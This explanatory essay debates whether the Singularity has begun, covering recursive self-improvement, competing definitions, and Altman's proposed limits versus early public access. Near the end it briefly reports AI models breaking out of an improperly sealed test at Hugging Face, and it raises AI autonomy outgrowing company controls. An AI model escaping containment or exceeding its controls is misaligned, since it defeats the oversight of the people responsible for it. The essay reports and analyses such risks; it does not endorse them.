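In October, Klainerman gave another reason not to read too much into such results, arguing that mathematics is more than proving theorems. Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula of the usual kind solves equations of the fifth degree, and mathematicians have largely forgotten his original argument. Évariste Galois explained why there is no such formula, in terms of the symmetries of the solutions, and his theory changed algebra. Klainerman doubts that a system trained on a fixed objective could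 invent a framework like that, and asks what the "loss function" (the score that training tries to reduce) would be for discovering calculus.

The question is fair for anyone who expects AI to replace mathematicians, but it matters less to the Singularity unless building better AI also requires a Galois. A good deal of improvement may need only an Abel, since in *TasteVal* models outdid human experts at choosing AI research experiments mostly by combining known methods.

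### "Already entering"

Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter about AI and education, considers it settled by the events of November that the Singularity has begun. He argues that AI now produces new knowledge and that some of it goes into building better AI: "that loop is what the word Singularity was always about". He says the "real headline" is the three-month gap between the partial result on the Riemann hypothesis and the full proof.

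Under the growth definition, the loop he describes is the right thing to look for, but it amounts to runaway growth only if each round makes the next one faster. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Live Science that people have used tools to make better tools since the age of flint, and in computing since the first compilers. A single interval of three months gives only a speed, so to show acceleration Bauschard would need at least two intervals, with the second shorter than the first, on problems of similar difficulty.

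His most relevant example is matrix multiplication, the basic operation of modern AI. In October, OpenAI published a proof that the work needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices grows no faster than about n^2.25, down from the previous record of about n^2.37. For matrices with 10,000 rows, the two expressions differ by a factor of about 3. But the exponents leave out a constant factor, which was so large in the methods behind earlier records that they were useless at practical sizes. The discovery would count as part of a runaway if it made a model cheaper to train, but the exponent alone does not show that it would.

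Another of his examples is evidence against the complaint that people direct everything. Google's Cogentic system, a team of AI agents, posted six mathematical papers in a day, and Google says that no human was involved beyond the initial prompt. In mathematics, people can apparently direct the work with just a sentence or two. AI research will be harder to hand over, because testing its ideas requires experiments, which take time.

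### Tests that pull in different directions

Marcus complained that none of the chief executives had defined "the Singularity", so he tried several definitions himself. He argued that there was no age of abundance, that people had not merged with computers, that the future had not become completely unpredictable, and that people could still switch the machines off if they wanted to. To test whether Good's ultraintelligent machine existed, he listed ten things that AI as good as the best humans should be able to do, and judged that current AI could do at most two of them.

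Altman did not define the Singularity, so it was sensible for Marcus to try every definition. But some of his evidence bears on only some of them. He points to companies that cut staff because of AI and then quietly rehired people. This is evidence about deployment, and a laboratory could have a superhuman model while its customers were still rehiring. One of his ten tasks is to make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. There is no Nobel Prize for mathematics, but after November it would be hard to deny that AI had done something comparable in that field.

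Seth set the strictest test, saying that the Singularity has "got to be good at everything and change everything". This requires meeting both the growth definition and the deployment definition. A superhuman mind in a locked building would fail, and so would a billion competent but ordinary machine workers that transformed the economy. Meeting the test would leave no doubt, but it would happen later than meeting any of the others, and Seth accepts that people may recognise the Singularity only in hindsight.

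Even a complete history of the next century would not settle most of these disputes, because they are about what "the Singularity" means. *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (van Rooyen, 2026) describes an exception: two South African experts who agreed on the test but disagreed on whether it had been met. They disagree about the facts, so better evidence could resolve their dispute.

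### Limits or access

In December Altman also called for shared limits on how fast and how far AI may improve itself. He said he was not confident that people could "push the button on full RSI" (recursive self-improvement) without anything going wrong. A week earlier he and his colleague Greg Brockman had proposed a limit on how much smarter than people AI may become, rather than on the speed or extent of its self-improvement.

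Altman wanted to cap AI's level of intelligence so that people could still understand AI and "make good predictions about the future". Yudkowsky's event-horizon school uses "the Singularity" to mean the loss of that ability, so in that sense Altman wants to postpone the event he says is about to happen. He thinks the limit need not be permanent, because he expects people to become smarter too. Such a limit would be hard to define because there is no agreed scale for intelligence.

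Sanders reports that limits seemed more important to him than a guarantee that the public could use each new model before the laboratory used it to automate research. Such a guarantee would reverse the usual order, in which a laboratory uses a model for self-improvement before releasing it.

Suppose that each model takes three months to build with the help of the last, and that tests before release take another three. A laboratory that uses each model for research as soon as it is built completes four generations a year, while one that must wait for release completes two. If each generation doubles capability, waiting cuts growth from sixteenfold a year to fourfold. Access first therefore keeps the public from falling behind the researchers and also slows growth, as the delay before internal use does in Li and colleagues' model.

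The rule would not reliably slow development. Safety testing would delay research as well as sales, so laboratories would have a stronger motive to cut the tests short. The rule also sets no upper limit, and it would give attackers access to each new model before anyone could use it to automate research. A limit on self-improvement avoids these problems but does not ensure access, because a company could stay at the limit and keep its best model to itself.

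The choice between limits and early access depends partly on which danger one puts first. Limits guard against machine intelligence growing beyond human control, the main fear under the growth definition, while early access guards against a few people having a technology that everyone else lacks. Altman's 2025 essay addressed both concerns. It proposed first solving the alignment problem, which means getting AI to act on what people really want, and then making superintelligence cheap and widely available. But it did not propose limiting the pace, and it ended with the hope that humanity would "scale smoothly, exponentially and uneventfully through superintelligence". By December he called himself a natural-born accelerationist who had come to his new conclusion with regret.

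### What each side gains from its definition

A loose definition is useful to people who are raising money. Andreas Dengel, of the German research centre DFKI, points out that Altman's statements shape expectations and attract investment. Musk's January claim coincided with the close of a $20 billion funding round for his company xAI. Electrek (2026) accuses him of trying to link Tesla to the excitement about AI while its car sales fall, and notes that he predicted AGI by 2025 and then moved the date to 2026. A missed AGI forecast is embarrassing, but his claim that "we have entered the Singularity" can't be tested in the same way because he has not said what would make it false.

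The newsletter fasterplease, in *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, reads Altman's word "gentle" as an attempt to persuade people that the impact will be big but manageable. thezvi, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, objects that Altman's essay tries to convince readers that everything will be fine when by default it won't be. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, charges more broadly that technology leaders present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe.

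These motives are good reasons to ask for a definition, but they do not show that the claims are false, since investors also fund things that are already happening. Axios reports that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left to start a company that will first use its automated research system to improve its own AI. People who make such bets are probably sincere, though they may be wrong.

Critics have interests as well. Marcus took his ten tasks from a bet with the AI researcher Miles Brundage, so he has a stake in a demanding standard. A strict definition also suits Riemer and Peter, who blame OpenAI's engineering for the break-in at Hugging Face. They argue that talk of an AI "going rogue" excuses that engineering by making the break-in sound like an awakening, and they are right that a properly sealed test would have kept the models in. But a strict definition can also make people complacent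 if they take "not yet the Singularity" to mean "not yet dangerous". The technology executive Robert Szczerba, whom The Week quotes, sees no evidence of a runaway. He still thinks companies should already know what their AI systems can do without supervision and what would show that autonomy was outgrowing their controls.
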